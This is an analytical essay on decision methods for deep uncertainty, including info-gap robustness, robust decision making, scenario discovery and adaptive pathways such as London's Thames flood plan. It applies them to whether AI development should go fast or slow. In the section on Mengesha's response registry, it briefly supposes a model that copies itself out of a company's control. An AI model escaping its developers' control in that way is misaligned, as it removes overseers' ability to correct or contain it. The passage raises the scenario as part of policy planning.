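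Take as best estimates the figures that introduced the running example: an AI risk of 5%, a delay risk of 1% and a delay that halves AI risk, for a total risk of 5% under Fast and 3.5% under Slow. Researchers have studied delay risk much less than AI risk, so suppose that its error grows faster. At horizon *k*, AI risk may be up to *k* times higher or lower than the estimate, and delay risk up to *k*² times. At *k* = 2, for example, AI risk may be anywhere from 2.5% to 10% and delay risk anywhere from 0.25% to 4%. (Ben-Haim's horizons start at zero. Here *k* = 1 means that the estimates are exactly right, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

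The worst future within any horizon is the one where both risks are at their highest, so the total risk to check is

Fast: 0.05*k*

Slow: 1 − (1 − 0.01*k*²)(1 − 0.025*k*)

Setting each equal to the tolerated risk gives the largest error factor *k* that each option survives.

| Highest tolerated risk | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 13.4% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
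| 30% | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Slow is more robust if the total risk must stay under 10%, and Fast is more robust if it may reach 20%. Ben-Haim calls this a preference reversal, meaning that the better option depends on what the decision maker needs. Compared with Fast, Slow removes 2.5% × *k* of AI risk and adds roughly 1% × *k*² of delay risk, where *k* is the error factor. The reduction in AI risk is larger until *k* reaches about 2.5, or 2.7 in the exact calculation, where both options carry a total risk of about 13%.

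A government willing to run a higher risk sets a looser requirement, which fails only when the estimates are badly wrong. The estimate of delay risk is assumed to be the one that can be most wrong, so such a government should choose speed even if it has no preference for speed itself.

Choosing the requirement is also difficult. Ben-Haim's examples include a regulator that requires a failure rate below one in a million per year. If a government set the limit for AI at 1%, both paces would exceed it even if the estimates were exactly right, and the theory would give no reason to choose either. Häggström expects most people to reject a 1% risk of being killed by AI, while risks of up to 97% are acceptable under Bostrom's first model. People who can't agree on a worst case may find it just as hard to agree on a tolerable risk.

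If we add Halt, which removes AI risk and doubles delay risk, it is the most robust option for tolerated risks below about 11%. Slow is the most robust between 11% and 13%, and Fast is the most robust above that. Adding Halt doesn't change the robustness of Fast or Slow, because an option's robustness doesn't depend on which other options are available. Info-gap analysis therefore avoids the menu problem of minimax regret, in which adding Halt could reverse the choice between Fast and Slow.

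With a 10% limit, Fast and Slow are nearly tied, at 2.0 and 2.2. Ben-Haim suggests breaking such ties with the windfall function. If the hoped-for windfall is a total risk of only 1%, Fast makes this possible if the estimate of AI risk could be five times too high. Slow needs an error factor of only 2.8, so it is the better choice by this test. If the hoped-for windfall is instead a set of new cures within a few years, only Fast can produce it, however favourable the errors in the two risks are.

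### The rate at which errors grow

Squaring the error in delay risk is a modelling choice, and other choices are just as easy to defend. In the table below, Fast always tolerates 2.0 with a 10% limit and 4.0 with a 20% limit.

| Assumption about error | Slow, 10% limit | Slow, 20% limit | Tolerated risk at which the curves cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay risk grows by *k* | 2.9 | 6.0 | never |
| Delay risk grows by *k*² | 2.2 | 3.5 | 13% |
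| Delay risk grows by *k*³ | 1.8 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Delay risk grows by *k*², and the risk reduction may be *k* times smaller | 1.9 | 3.0 | 8% |

If the two errors grow together, Slow is more robust at every requirement. With the cube, Fast is already more robust at a 10% limit. Dropping the assumption that delay is certain to halve AI risk, as in the last row, is enough by itself to make Fast more robust at 10%.

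The median researcher's estimate of AI risk is 26 times the superforecasters'. The estimates of delay risk derived from Ord differ by a factor of 30, depending on which dangers one counts, and they leave out reckless rivals and sudden jumps in capability, so it is reasonable to let delay risk have the larger error. But the evidence doesn't favour a square over a cube, and with a 10% limit the ranking depends on that choice.

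### Which pace is the innovation?

Ben-Haim applies the theory most often to what he calls the innovation dilemma, a choice between a new option that looks better but is poorly understood and a familiar one that is less promising. The chosen option must meet some critical need, which the familiar one may or may not do. *The Innovation Dilemma* (Ben-Haim 2017) usually compares a new technology with a standard procedure.

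In the running example, Slow is the innovation in that pattern, because it has the better estimate, 3.5% against 5%, but is more exposed to error. Fast can seem more like the innovation, since it brings an untested technology sooner, while Slow keeps people in a world they know for another ten years. But there is a case for giving Slow that role. Fast continues what the leading companies are already doing, whereas a coordinated ten-year slowdown would need verification technology and institutions that nobody has built. Slow also still leads to superintelligence, only later.

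Other estimates can produce the dilemma in its original form. If AI risk and delay risk are both 1%, Fast looks better, with a total risk of 1% against 1.5% for Slow. Suppose someone considers AI risk less well understood than delay risk, so its error grows by *k*² and the error in delay risk by *k*. Fast is then more robust for tolerated risks below 3.8%, and Slow above that. So a strict requirement can favour either pace, depending on which has the lower estimated total risk. Ben-Haim's *Info-Gap Theory* (2025) describes the resolution of such dilemmas as "never unambiguous".

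He also makes the stronger claim that the more robust option is often more likely to meet the requirement, even though the analyst has used no probabilities. In the simplest case, one option has a certain outcome. If that outcome meets the requirement, choosing it guarantees success, and if it doesn't, switching to another option can't make success less likely. Ben-Haim extends the argument to cases where both options are uncertain, though he says it doesn't always hold.

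It can fail for the choice of pace. With a 20% limit on total risk, Fast is more robust than Slow (4.0 against 3.5). But Fast meets that limit only if AI risk is at most 20%. In all those futures Slow meets it too, provided delay risk is at most 10%, because its total risk is then at most 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Slow also meets the limit in many futures where AI risk is above 20%. For anyone confident that delay risk is below 10%, Slow is therefore at least as likely as Fast to meet the limit, whatever probabilities they assign within that range. Fast's lead comes entirely from futures with a delay risk above 11%, twelve times the highest figure derived from Ord.

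### Sniedovich's objections

The theory's most persistent critic is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, who has argued against it in writing since 2006. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he first disputes Ben-Haim's claim that info-gap theory is radically different from earlier decision theories, by proving that info-gap robustness is a case of Wald's maximin. In his proof, the decision maker chooses an option and a horizon together, and the pair is judged by the worst future within that horizon. The payoff is the size of the horizon if the option still meets the requirement in that future, and zero if it doesn't. The pair with the best guaranteed payoff consists of the most robust option and a horizon equal to its robustness.

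Ordinary maximin produces the same preference reversal in the running example, but its input is a range of futures instead of a tolerated risk. At *k* = 2, AI risk can reach 10% and delay risk 4%. The highest total risk is then 8.8% under Slow and 10% under Fast, so Slow is the maximin choice. At *k* = 4, the limits are 20% and 16%, and the highest total risk is 24% under Slow and 20% under Fast, so the maximin choice is Fast.

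Ben-Haim replies that the two methods serve people with different information. Someone who can name a sensible worst case can ask how bad it would be, while someone who can't may still be able to say what outcome is acceptable and ask how much error is compatible with it. In his view, when nobody can set a narrower limit, the worst case is usually too extreme to be useful. That is true here, because if both risks can be as high as 100%, the worst case at either pace is certain catastrophe, and maximin rates the two paces equal. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, answers that a maximin model can include an acceptability requirement and handle unbounded ranges. He is right about the mathematics, but info-gap can be a special case of maximin and still be convenient, and he says that using maximin isn't the flaw in info-gap theory.

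His more serious objection is that the analysis is local, meaning that robustness depends only on futures between the best estimate and the nearest failure. Sniedovich proves that enlarging the set of possible futures beyond that point, by any amount, leaves the answer unchanged. An option gets the same score whether it fails or succeeds in almost all of those other futures. Engineers have used this measure since the 1960s, under the name radius of stability, to find how large a disturbance a system can take near its normal operating point. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) calls the measure "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and there are no likelihoods for where the truth lies.

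He illustrates the problem with an investor who needs a return of at least 10 from two assets. If the best estimates of their returns are 16 and 14, the most robust plan is to put 60% of the money in the first asset. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the share is half. Changing the estimates while keeping their sum at 30 can shift the recommended share anywhere from 0% to 100%. He argues that under severe uncertainty the investor has no good reason to trust one pair of estimates over another, and so can't justify trusting the plan.

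### Replies to the charge of locality

Ben-Haim says this criticism "misses the point". Every method starts from the analyst's models. Confidence in the conclusion is justified only near the estimate if the calculated robustness is small, but much further from it if the robustness is large, and the analyst has to judge whether it is small or large.

Other users of the theory have tried to repair it by adding an assumption. In a 2009 application to flood risk, Hall and Harvey assumed that values become less likely the further they lie from the estimate. In 2010, Hine and Hall assumed that the true value lies in a cluster around the estimate. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Sniedovich points out that neither assumption is part of Ben-Haim's theory, which involves no claims about likelihood. Either assumption gives a reason to start from the estimate, but it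 also brings back a rough probability judgement. The parties share no such judgement about AI risk, since the superforecasters would centre the cluster near 0.4% and the AI Futures Project near 75%.

Ecologists took up the theory early and have argued about it since. Gelman (2009) quotes a correspondent who had published papers using info-gap theory and had come to suspect that it was a variant of existing methods. Burgman and Regan defended it in a journal letter, saying it filled a gap in ecological applications. Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, replied that others had filled any such gap decades earlier. In a 2013 review of the ecological work, which Sniedovich quotes, Hayes and colleagues listed four concerns: sensitivity to the initial estimates, the local analysis, arbitrary choices about how errors grow, and ideas of plausibility added without a basis in the theory.

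A more modest defence is that the curves can help people see a trade-off without ranking the options. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes info-gap theory and similar tools as mainly procedures for framing a decision, not decision theories in the philosopher's sense, and a climate study comparing info-gap with RDM takes a similar position. Ben-Haim's own books do rank options by robustness, but the modest use is easier to justify for the choice of pace. A committee could learn from the curves that delay risk becomes the main threat to Slow once the estimates are wrong by a factor of more than about 2.5, then ask whether errors that large are credible.

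### When the starting point decides

Published estimates of AI risk give a direct test of the dispute. The table varies only the best estimate of AI risk, keeping the limit on total risk at 10%, the best estimate of delay risk at 0.3% (Ord's figure for engineered pandemics) and the original rule for errors.

| Best estimate of AI risk | Fast tolerates | Slow tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 26 | 5.5 |
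| 5% (running example) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% (median researcher) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 75% (AI Futures Project) | fails at once | fails at once |

Fast is more robust when the starting estimate is below about 2.4%. Above that, Slow is more robust, until the estimate is so high that neither can meet the limit. The ranking therefore depends on the number the parties disagree about. Much smaller changes can matter too. With delay risk back at 1%, lowering the estimate of AI risk from 5% to 4% puts Fast ahead, by 2.5 to 2.4.

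Sniedovich's objection therefore holds for the ranking. He recommends the usual remedy, which is to examine the whole range of possible values instead of only those near one estimate. This is easy with two or three unknowns but requires a computer when there are dozens.

Ben-Haim's reply is more convincing when applied to the size of the scores. A tolerance of 2 is small when respected estimates differ by a factor of 26, so an analyst who starts at 5% should conclude that neither pace is robust, which is useful to know. The superforecasters' row is harder for him. Fast's tolerance there is 26, but the median researcher's estimate is right at that limit, and the AI Futures Project's is nearly 200 times the starting value. Whether 26 is large enough depends on how high AI risk could credibly be, so the analyst still needs the upper limit that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

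## Robust decision making: testing strategies against many futures

In robust decision making (RDM), analysts test each strategy across the whole range of futures rather than starting from a central estimate and adding a margin of error. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions.

The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, researchers who distrusted the simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the coming battle. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the voyage left two months for the analysis. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. RDM's developers later decided that the sceptics had set the wrong test. A model that can't predict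 a battle may still help an admiral choose which ships to send, if it shows which mix does well under many assumptions.

### A plan that can change course

RDM's first well-known result came from climate policy. *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits*, by Lempert and two co-authors, tested two policies that people were then advocating. "Do-a-Little" made no near-term cuts in emissions. "Emissions-Stabilization" held world emissions close to their 1990 level until the middle of the 21st century. A third, adaptive strategy began between the two and could later cut emissions at least as fast as Emissions-Stabilization if climate damage rose or the cost of cutting fell quickly enough.

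Each fixed policy did well in futures that matched its assumptions but could fail severely in others, while the adaptive strategy avoided the large errors. The team also averaged the results under a wide range of beliefs about which futures were likely. *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* (2000), an essay on this work, reports that the adaptive strategy did significantly better on average than both fixed policies unless predictions of the future were about 95% accurate.

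The essay concedes that this is unsurprising, since a self-correcting plan ought to beat fixed ones. A critic might add that governments revise their policies anyway, so none follows a fixed one for fifty years. The essay replies that, in that case, analysts should study how to begin and manage the process of revision, instead of calculating the best fixed policy and recalculating it every few years.

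In later work, the near-term rate of emissions cuts was the part of a robust strategy that depended most on beliefs about the future, and the response to new technology depended on them least. International negotiators had focused their talks on the near-term rate. The date at which AI reaches a given capability may be a similarly poor focus for negotiations.

### The procedure

A second climate study, *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), shows the whole procedure. It examines whether governments should subsidise low-emission technology as well as tax carbon. Economic theory favours the tax alone unless markets fail in some way, and nobody knew how badly they would.

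An RDM study starts by sorting the problem under four letters, XLRM. Ideally the people who disagree about the decision do this together with the analysts. For the carbon study, the letters stand for the following:

- X, the exogenous uncertainties, which the decision maker can't control: thirty inputs, such as the damage from climate change and how quickly new technology gets cheaper as more people use it
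- L, the policy levers: a carbon tax and a technology subsidy
- R, the relationships that link actions to results: a simulation in which many producers choose between energy technologies and learn from others who have tried them
- M, the measures of success: mainly the value of world economic output from 1995 to 2045

Both the tax and the subsidy could adjust automatically. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but fell back to $100 if the world economy shrank. The subsidy paid 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended once that technology had half the market, or after fifteen years if its share was still below a fifth.

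The next step is to generate the futures. Robalino and Lempert used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates, to find sets of inputs that fitted the known facts. With each set, the simulation had to reproduce the market shares of 1995 and current emissions. No technology could go from 1% to 50% of the market in less than twenty years, which would be faster than the historical record. The search found 1,611 sets that met these conditions, but the emissions they produced later in the 21st century differed by more than a factor of ten.

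Analysts then look for the conditions that separate success from failure. Robalino and Lempert did this with regression and plots. They identified the four features of the technology market that mattered most and added climate damage as a fifth. They then compared the strategies over a grid of values for these five, holding the other inputs at their averages. The tax alone did best where producers had similar tastes and gained little from mass production or from one another's experience. The combination of tax and subsidy did better almost everywhere else, and a subsidy alone was never a workable response.

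Later studies automate this step, called scenario discovery, most often with PRIM, the patient rule induction method. PRIM begins with the full range of every input and cuts a thin slice off one end of one range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures. Repeating this leaves a box that a few conditions can describe. An alternative, CART (classification and regression trees), splits the futures in two at the value of one input that best separates failures from successes, then splits each part again.

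A box's coverage is the share of all failures that it contains, and its density is the share of futures inside it that are failures. Shrinking a box usually raises its density and lowers its coverage. Adding conditions can improve both but makes the result harder to explain to a minister, so the analyst has to weigh coverage and density against simplicity.

Once the parties know these conditions, they compare the gains and losses from each strategy and try to design a better one. They also look for evidence against their own conclusion. Robalino and Lempert searched about 5,000 further points for futures in which the tax alone beat the combination. Outside the conditions they had already found, the exceptions were cases with no learning between producers, cases with little learning and identical tastes, and cases where the cost of energy had no effect on growth. At some other points, the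 results varied too much by chance to tell which strategy was better. Such a search can't prove that no further exceptions exist.

The conclusion still depends on the simulation's assumptions. Robalino and Lempert assume that producers learn about a technology by asking others at random, though they call this almost certainly a poor picture of real business networks. Running the model thousands of times does not correct a mistake present in every run.

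### Doing acceptably in most futures

RDM has no single rule for choosing the winner. Some studies use minimax regret, but the rule closest to the spirit of the method is the domain criterion, which the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in 1962. In its original form it picks the strategy that does best in the most futures. RDM analysts often ask for an acceptable result instead of the best one, for instance a regret no higher than some limit *t*. The score of strategy *a* is then

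*D*(*a*) = the share of futures *f* in which *R*(*a*, *f*) ≤ *t*

and the strategy with the highest score wins. The limit can also apply to the outcome itself, such as a total risk of catastrophe of at most 10%. The criterion only counts failures, so it takes no account of how bad they are. A strategy that fails slightly in 20% of futures scores worse than one that ends in disaster in 19%.

McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) define robustness differently in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* They call a strategy robust if it gives up a little expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. They added an abrupt climate threshold to DICE, a standard economic model of climate change, and allowed for learning and for uncertainty about the model's structure. They compared the usual rule of maximising expected utility with two rules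 from finance that give the worst cases more weight. The more robust strategies involved spending more on cutting emissions in the near term. Reducing the uncertainty was also worth more under the two cautious rules.

This result does not apply to slower AI development, because Slow, unlike an early cut in emissions, can itself end in catastrophe.

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) tests whether the choice of method matters. It applies both RDM and info-gap theory to choosing an emissions path when the climate might respond abruptly beyond an unknown threshold, which governments might learn about over time. The methods differ in the order of the analysis, in how they treat gains and losses, and in how they handle imprecise probabilities. Their recommendations for emissions were similar but not identical. Their recommendations for the pace of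 AI development, worked through below, differ more.

### The choice of pace as an RDM study

The running example fits easily into an XLRM table, which also shows how much a serious study would have to add.

| | Running example | A fuller study |
|---|---|---|
| X, uncertainties | AI risk *p*, delay risk *q*, risk reduction *r* | When AI automates AI research; how hard alignment is; whether rivals join a slowdown and keep to it; how many chips accumulate; how fast the danger from engineered pandemics grows |
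| L, levers | Fast, Slow, Halt | Limits on training runs, chips or automated research; spending on safety; verification; conditions for changing pace |
| R, relationships | The formulas for survival | A simulation linking computing power, capabilities, safety research, the behaviour of companies and states, and other dangers |
| M, measures | The chance of survival | Survival, deaths from disease, income, and who controls advanced AI |

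The bottom row covers disagreement about values, which the other methods mostly leave out. An RDM study can report survival and deaths from disease separately, so readers who share Bostrom's concern for people alive now and readers who care most about later generations can use the same model runs.

The example has so few unknowns that the shares of futures can be calculated without a computer search. AI risk again ranges from 0.1% to 50%, and delay risk from 0.01% to 10%. If both are spread evenly on a log scale and *r* is one half, Slow gives the better chance of survival in about 68% of futures. That share falls to 56% if *r* is 20% and rises to 74% if *r* is 91%.

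In 39% of these futures, the two options are within one percentage point of each other and the choice hardly matters, so it makes sense to count a strategy as failing only if its regret exceeds one point. By this standard, Fast fails in 42% of futures and Slow in 19%, so Slow is the better choice under the domain criterion.

The conditions under which each strategy fails are more informative than how often it fails. Fast fails only in futures where AI risk is above 2%, and it fails in 82% of those. Slow fails in 96% of the futures where AI risk is below 5% and delay risk is above 2%, and these futures account for 76% of its failures.

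Under these conditions, anyone who accepts the 0.9% derived from Ord as the highest credible delay risk can rule out a failure of Slow, because its regret can't exceed the delay risk. Slow fails only for people who also expect substantial danger from reckless rivals, a sudden jump in capability, or disasters that Ord's figures understate. Someone who accepts both the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI risk and Ord's 0.9% should prefer Fast by only 0.7 points. With the median researcher's 10% for AI risk and the same delay risk, Slow is better by 4.1 points.

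The next step is to revise the strategies. Slow does badly when AI risk is low, so an obvious change is to end the slowdown early if the risk proves to be low. Under this new strategy, Test First, development begins slowly and researchers measure the AI risk after two years. If it is below 2%, development continues at full speed, and otherwise the slowdown runs its full ten years. Suppose the first two years bring a fifth of the delay risk and, to be cautious, no gain in safety by themselves. Test First then stays within one point of the best option in 91% of futures, compared with 81% for Slow and 58% for Fast.

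This result assumes a perfect test. Bostrom argues that tests have trouble distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so we should not expect them to detect whether a risk is above or below 2%. If a test wrongly passed a system with an AI risk of 50%, the regret would be almost as large as Fast's maximum of 0.250. A fuller study would therefore treat the test's accuracy as another uncertainty and run the strategies again.

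### What counting futures assumes

All these shares depend on how the analyst samples the futures. The table below keeps the same ranges and formulas and changes only the scale on which the two risks are spread evenly.

| Share of futures in which ... | Log scale | Ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|
| Slow gives the better chance of survival | 68% | 81% |
| Slow is better if delay also loses 5% of the value of surviving | 24% | 65% |
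| Fast is within one point of the best option | 58% | 22% |
| Slow is within one point | 81% | 85% |
| Test First is within one point | 91% | 86% |

When AI risk is sampled evenly on a log scale, it is below 2% in 48% of futures, because the range from 0.1% to 2% takes up nearly half of the scale. On an ordinary scale, that range takes up only 4%, so nearly all futures have a high AI risk, which favours Slow. Test First also loses most of its advantage, because there are few futures with low AI risk for the test to find.

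The second row shows the most serious problem with choosing a strategy by counting the futures in which it wins. When losses from delay are moderate, Fast wins in 76% of futures on one scale and Slow wins in 65% on the other. Neither scale is neutral. When every run counts equally, drawing more runs from one part of the range has the same effect as assigning that part a higher probability. An analyst who reports that a strategy "succeeds in 80% of futures" has therefore used a probability distribution without stating or defending it.

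A more sophisticated search has the same problem. An algorithm designed to find varied futures generated the 1,611 in the carbon study, so they are not a sample from a probability distribution that anyone believed. The share of them in which a policy succeeds would partly reflect how the algorithm searches. Robalino and Lempert did not use such a share to choose a policy, but a reader who sees thousands of runs might easily mistake it for a probability of success.

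The results also depend on how success is measured. Instead of regret, the next table shows the share of futures in which each option keeps the total risk of catastrophe within a set limit.

| Highest tolerated risk | Fast, log scale | Slow, log scale | Fast, ordinary scale | Slow, ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 28% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 63% | 63% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 74% | 82% | 20% | 21% |
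| 20% | 85% | 95% | 40% | 63% |

Fast scores higher than Slow under a strict limit but lower under a loose one. The info-gap analysis of the same two options found the opposite, because it set no ceiling on the error in delay risk. Here delay risk is at most 10%, so it can't exceed a 20% limit by itself. The futures that exceed that limit have a high AI risk, which Slow halves. Slow stays within a 1% limit only if its AI risk and delay risk are both small, while Fast needs only a small AI risk.

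Both methods produce answers that are called robust, so a government that asks for "a robust strategy" without saying which kind could get either pace, depending on the method.

### Working backwards to the probabilities

RDM's developers answer the charge of hidden weights by treating the futures as a set of experiments and bringing in likelihoods at the end. Robalino and Lempert "proceed backwards" by asking which likelihoods would lead a decision maker to prefer one policy to the other. In their study, the combination of tax and subsidy was preferable if policymakers saw a probability of roughly a third that the benefits of early adoption to society were important. If credible probabilities become available later, analysts can apply them to the same runs.

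Suppose beliefs are spread evenly on a log scale both inside and outside the box of Slow's failures. Slow then gives a better average chance of survival than Fast unless the box is more than 47% likely. Drawing futures evenly on a log scale over the whole range makes the box only 15% likely, so someone could think it much more likely than that and still favor Slow.

This improves on a bare count because it makes the probability that matters explicit. A committee can ask its members whether they think there is at least a 47% chance that AI risk is below 5% and delay risk is above 2%. Many people would answer no, even if their estimates of AI risk differed widely.

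But the threshold still depends on how belief is spread within each region. If it is spread evenly on an ordinary scale, the threshold rises to 67%. If only survival counts, someone who gives the box a 30% probability should choose Slow on either scale, and someone who gives it 80% should choose Fast. For someone at 55%, the choice again depends on the hidden weights. Scenario discovery has the same weakness because its algorithm chooses boxes by counting runs, so the boxes can change with the sampling even though the line where Fast and Slow are equal does not. The box that covers 76% of Slow's failures in the original sampling covers only about half of them when the sampling is even on an ordinary scale, and PRIM might well choose a different box.

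RDM can also apply the domain criterion to probability distributions instead of futures. Analysts write down many distributions that reasonable people might hold and look for the strategy with the best expected result under most of them. Of the three distributions already averaged for the running example, two favour Slow and one favours Fast. That count means little, since an analyst could add any number of distributions on either side. It is more useful to know that the distribution favouring Fast rules out an AI risk above 10%.

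The practical case for RDM does not depend on whether a decision maker should then adopt a single set of probabilities. Even someone who intends to maximise expected value benefits from knowing the conditions under which each pace of development fails, because those conditions show which probabilities most need careful estimation.

### Exploratory modelling of AI policy

No one, including RAND, appears to have published an RDM study of the pace of AI development. Existing work consists of proposals, exercises with human players, and small sets of scenarios.

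In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) makes one of the most direct proposals for applying RDM to AI. Mengesha argues that the leading AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and leave out how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Each company sets its own thresholds for adding safeguards, by type of hazard. No existing rule would cover, for example, a model that copied itself out of a company's control but could not improve itself. Mengesha recommends RDM over relying on contested forecasts because the parties can disclose how they would respond to a danger even if they can't agree on how likely it is.

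The practical suggestion is a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file what they would do in every scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside for it. The authority would compare the filings to find gaps and conflicts. Companies might have to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The registry would use RDM's stress test but not its computation, since people would write both the scenarios and the responses. It would help in choosing a pace by showing whether other companies would slow down if one announced a slowdown, which is among the most important uncertainties under X.

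Mengesha also explains why such preparation is scarce. Everyone benefits from it, but the burden falls on those who must slow down or keep resources in reserve. Companies also gain from staying vague about their plans, because this preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. These incentives would make it hard to get honest information for a simulation of pace.

Other writers on AI governance have called for the full method. They propose simulating companies, governments and the public as separate agents with their own aims, running the simulations over tens of thousands of futures, and using algorithms to search for combinations of policies. The software for this already exists. The obstacles are building a model that its users would trust and finding policy organisations with the time to use it.

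RAND invented robust decision making but has studied advanced AI mostly by other means. The method would seem to suit the subject, since RAND researchers regard the pace at which artificial general intelligence might emerge as highly uncertain, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Instead, RAND has run games in which participants respond to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption caused by advanced AI and collects the preparations that players thought necessary. A report of the same title by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues covers another set of exercises in the series, about a robot insurgency. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a RAND essay, argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's strategy for competing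 in AI.

Games and simulations are good at different parts of the procedure. Players can think of responses that no programmer would have listed as levers, and can show how officials behave when short of time and information. But 26 games can't cover the combinations of even ten uncertain inputs, and players' choices differ between groups, so it is hard to tell which condition made a strategy fail.

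Governments have mostly used scenarios. In July 2026, the British Government Office for Science published five for testing AI policies, according to Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Five scenarios are easy for a busy department to remember and discuss. But a policy that works in all five may still fail in a future that falls between them, and the officials who write the scenarios decide in advance which uncertainties matter. Scenario discovery first tests policies across many futures, then builds scenarios from the futures in which the policies fail.

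*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) presents a guide developed with the support of Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. Like RDM, the guide is meant for risks whose probability, timing and severity nobody can estimate reliably. It advises governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the capacity to adapt. Much of this would be worthwhile at either pace, so it does not settle how fast to go. It would lower delay risk by making other disasters less likely to become catastrophes, and it would lower AI risk by containing the harm from AI.

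The hardest part of a full study would be deciding which futures to include. Robalino and Lempert could discard any set of inputs that failed to reproduce known market shares or that made a technology spread faster than the historical record supports. A model of AI pace could similarly use the growth of computing power and the capabilities of past systems to narrow the range of dates. Because nobody has yet built a superintelligence, these data would do little to narrow the estimates of AI risk or of the share of that risk that ten more years of research would remove. The included futures would vary on those two inputs about as widely as the modelers' opinions do.

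## Plans that change pace when agreed signs appear

Test First did better than either fixed pace in most futures because, like Lempert's 1996 adaptive climate strategy, it could change course. Adaptive planning provides a procedure for doing so.

### The parts of an adaptive plan

An adaptive plan begins with near-term actions that are worth taking in most futures. The planners then choose signposts, which they monitor to help tell which future is arriving. When a signpost reaches its trigger value, they carry out a prepared response, such as raising a wall or switching to another design.

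In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands combined these parts with a map of possible routes and called the method Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. For each action, analysts work out the conditions under which it stops meeting its objective. A sea wall might be good enough until the sea has risen by half a metre. Analysts then use projections to estimate when that will happen, perhaps 2050 if the sea rises quickly and 2090 if slowly. The map shows which other actions could take over at that point. Planners look for a first step that leaves many routes open.

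The map also shows when it will be too late to choose an option. If a new wall takes twenty years to build, planners have to decide on it twenty years before it is needed. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on the Thames, plots this calculation. Planners estimate when the signpost will reach its threshold, then subtract the time needed for planning and construction and a further margin in case the change comes faster than expected.

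### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, protects the city from storm tides. Its designers planned for it to last 60 years, using climate assumptions from the early 1970s. A major change to the defences takes an estimated 20 to 30 years, according to a case study by the German development agency GIZ (2024), so planning for the barrier's future began in 2003. Nobody could then give reliable odds on sea levels. The planners' central estimate was that extreme water levels would rise 0.9 metres by 2100, but their worst case was 4.2 metres, which they later cut to 2.7.

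The resulting plan, Thames Estuary 2100, came out in 2012. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives its physical triggers:

- Walls upstream of the barrier must be higher before the barrier has to close more than 50 times a year on average, since more closures would leave too little time for maintenance.
- Walls downstream must be higher before the water level that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year passes 5.24 metres at Southend, near the river's mouth.
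- The barrier needs an upgrade or a replacement before the same measure passes 6.5 metres at the barrier itself.

Sea level projections turn these triggers into deadlines. The upgraded or new barrier must be working by 2070, and officials must choose among seven options by 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. To keep the options open until they choose, the agency will need rights to the land for every one, including sites it may never use. Waiting otherwise has few drawbacks, because four of the seven have very similar balances of costs and benefits.

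The Environment Agency reviews ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and public attitudes to flooding, and updates the whole plan every ten years. According to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), new projections change when the walls must be raised, but not the heights they must reach. The same review found that the sea at Southend rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year from 1911 to 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990.

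Two years later the agency brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, attribute the change to a new simulation of how often the barrier will close, which included multi-year tidal cycles and newer climate data. The update also raised the time allowed for planning the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The planners had therefore underestimated how long their own response would take by a factor of two or three, even though they had a century of measurements of the river.

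Few plans of this kind have been running long enough to judge. Oxera's *Adaptive planning for pathways through uncertainty* cites a 2021 review that found only 37 case studies of methods for planning infrastructure under deep uncertainty. Four in five of these described what planners could do rather than what they had done.

### What an open option is worth

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to calculate the value of keeping an option open, using the example of wild land that nobody can restore once it is developed. Someone who makes a permanent choice cannot use what they learn later to change it. Waiting can therefore be better even when the permanent choice has the higher expected value given what is known now.

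In the running example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI risk is 21% and a four-in-five chance that it is 1%. The average is still 5%, and a ten-year delay still halves the risk. Suppose also that delay risk is 3%, well above the 0.9% derived from Ord, to allow for reckless rivals. A government that had to commit today should choose Fast, which gives a 95.0% chance of survival, compared with 94.6% for Slow.

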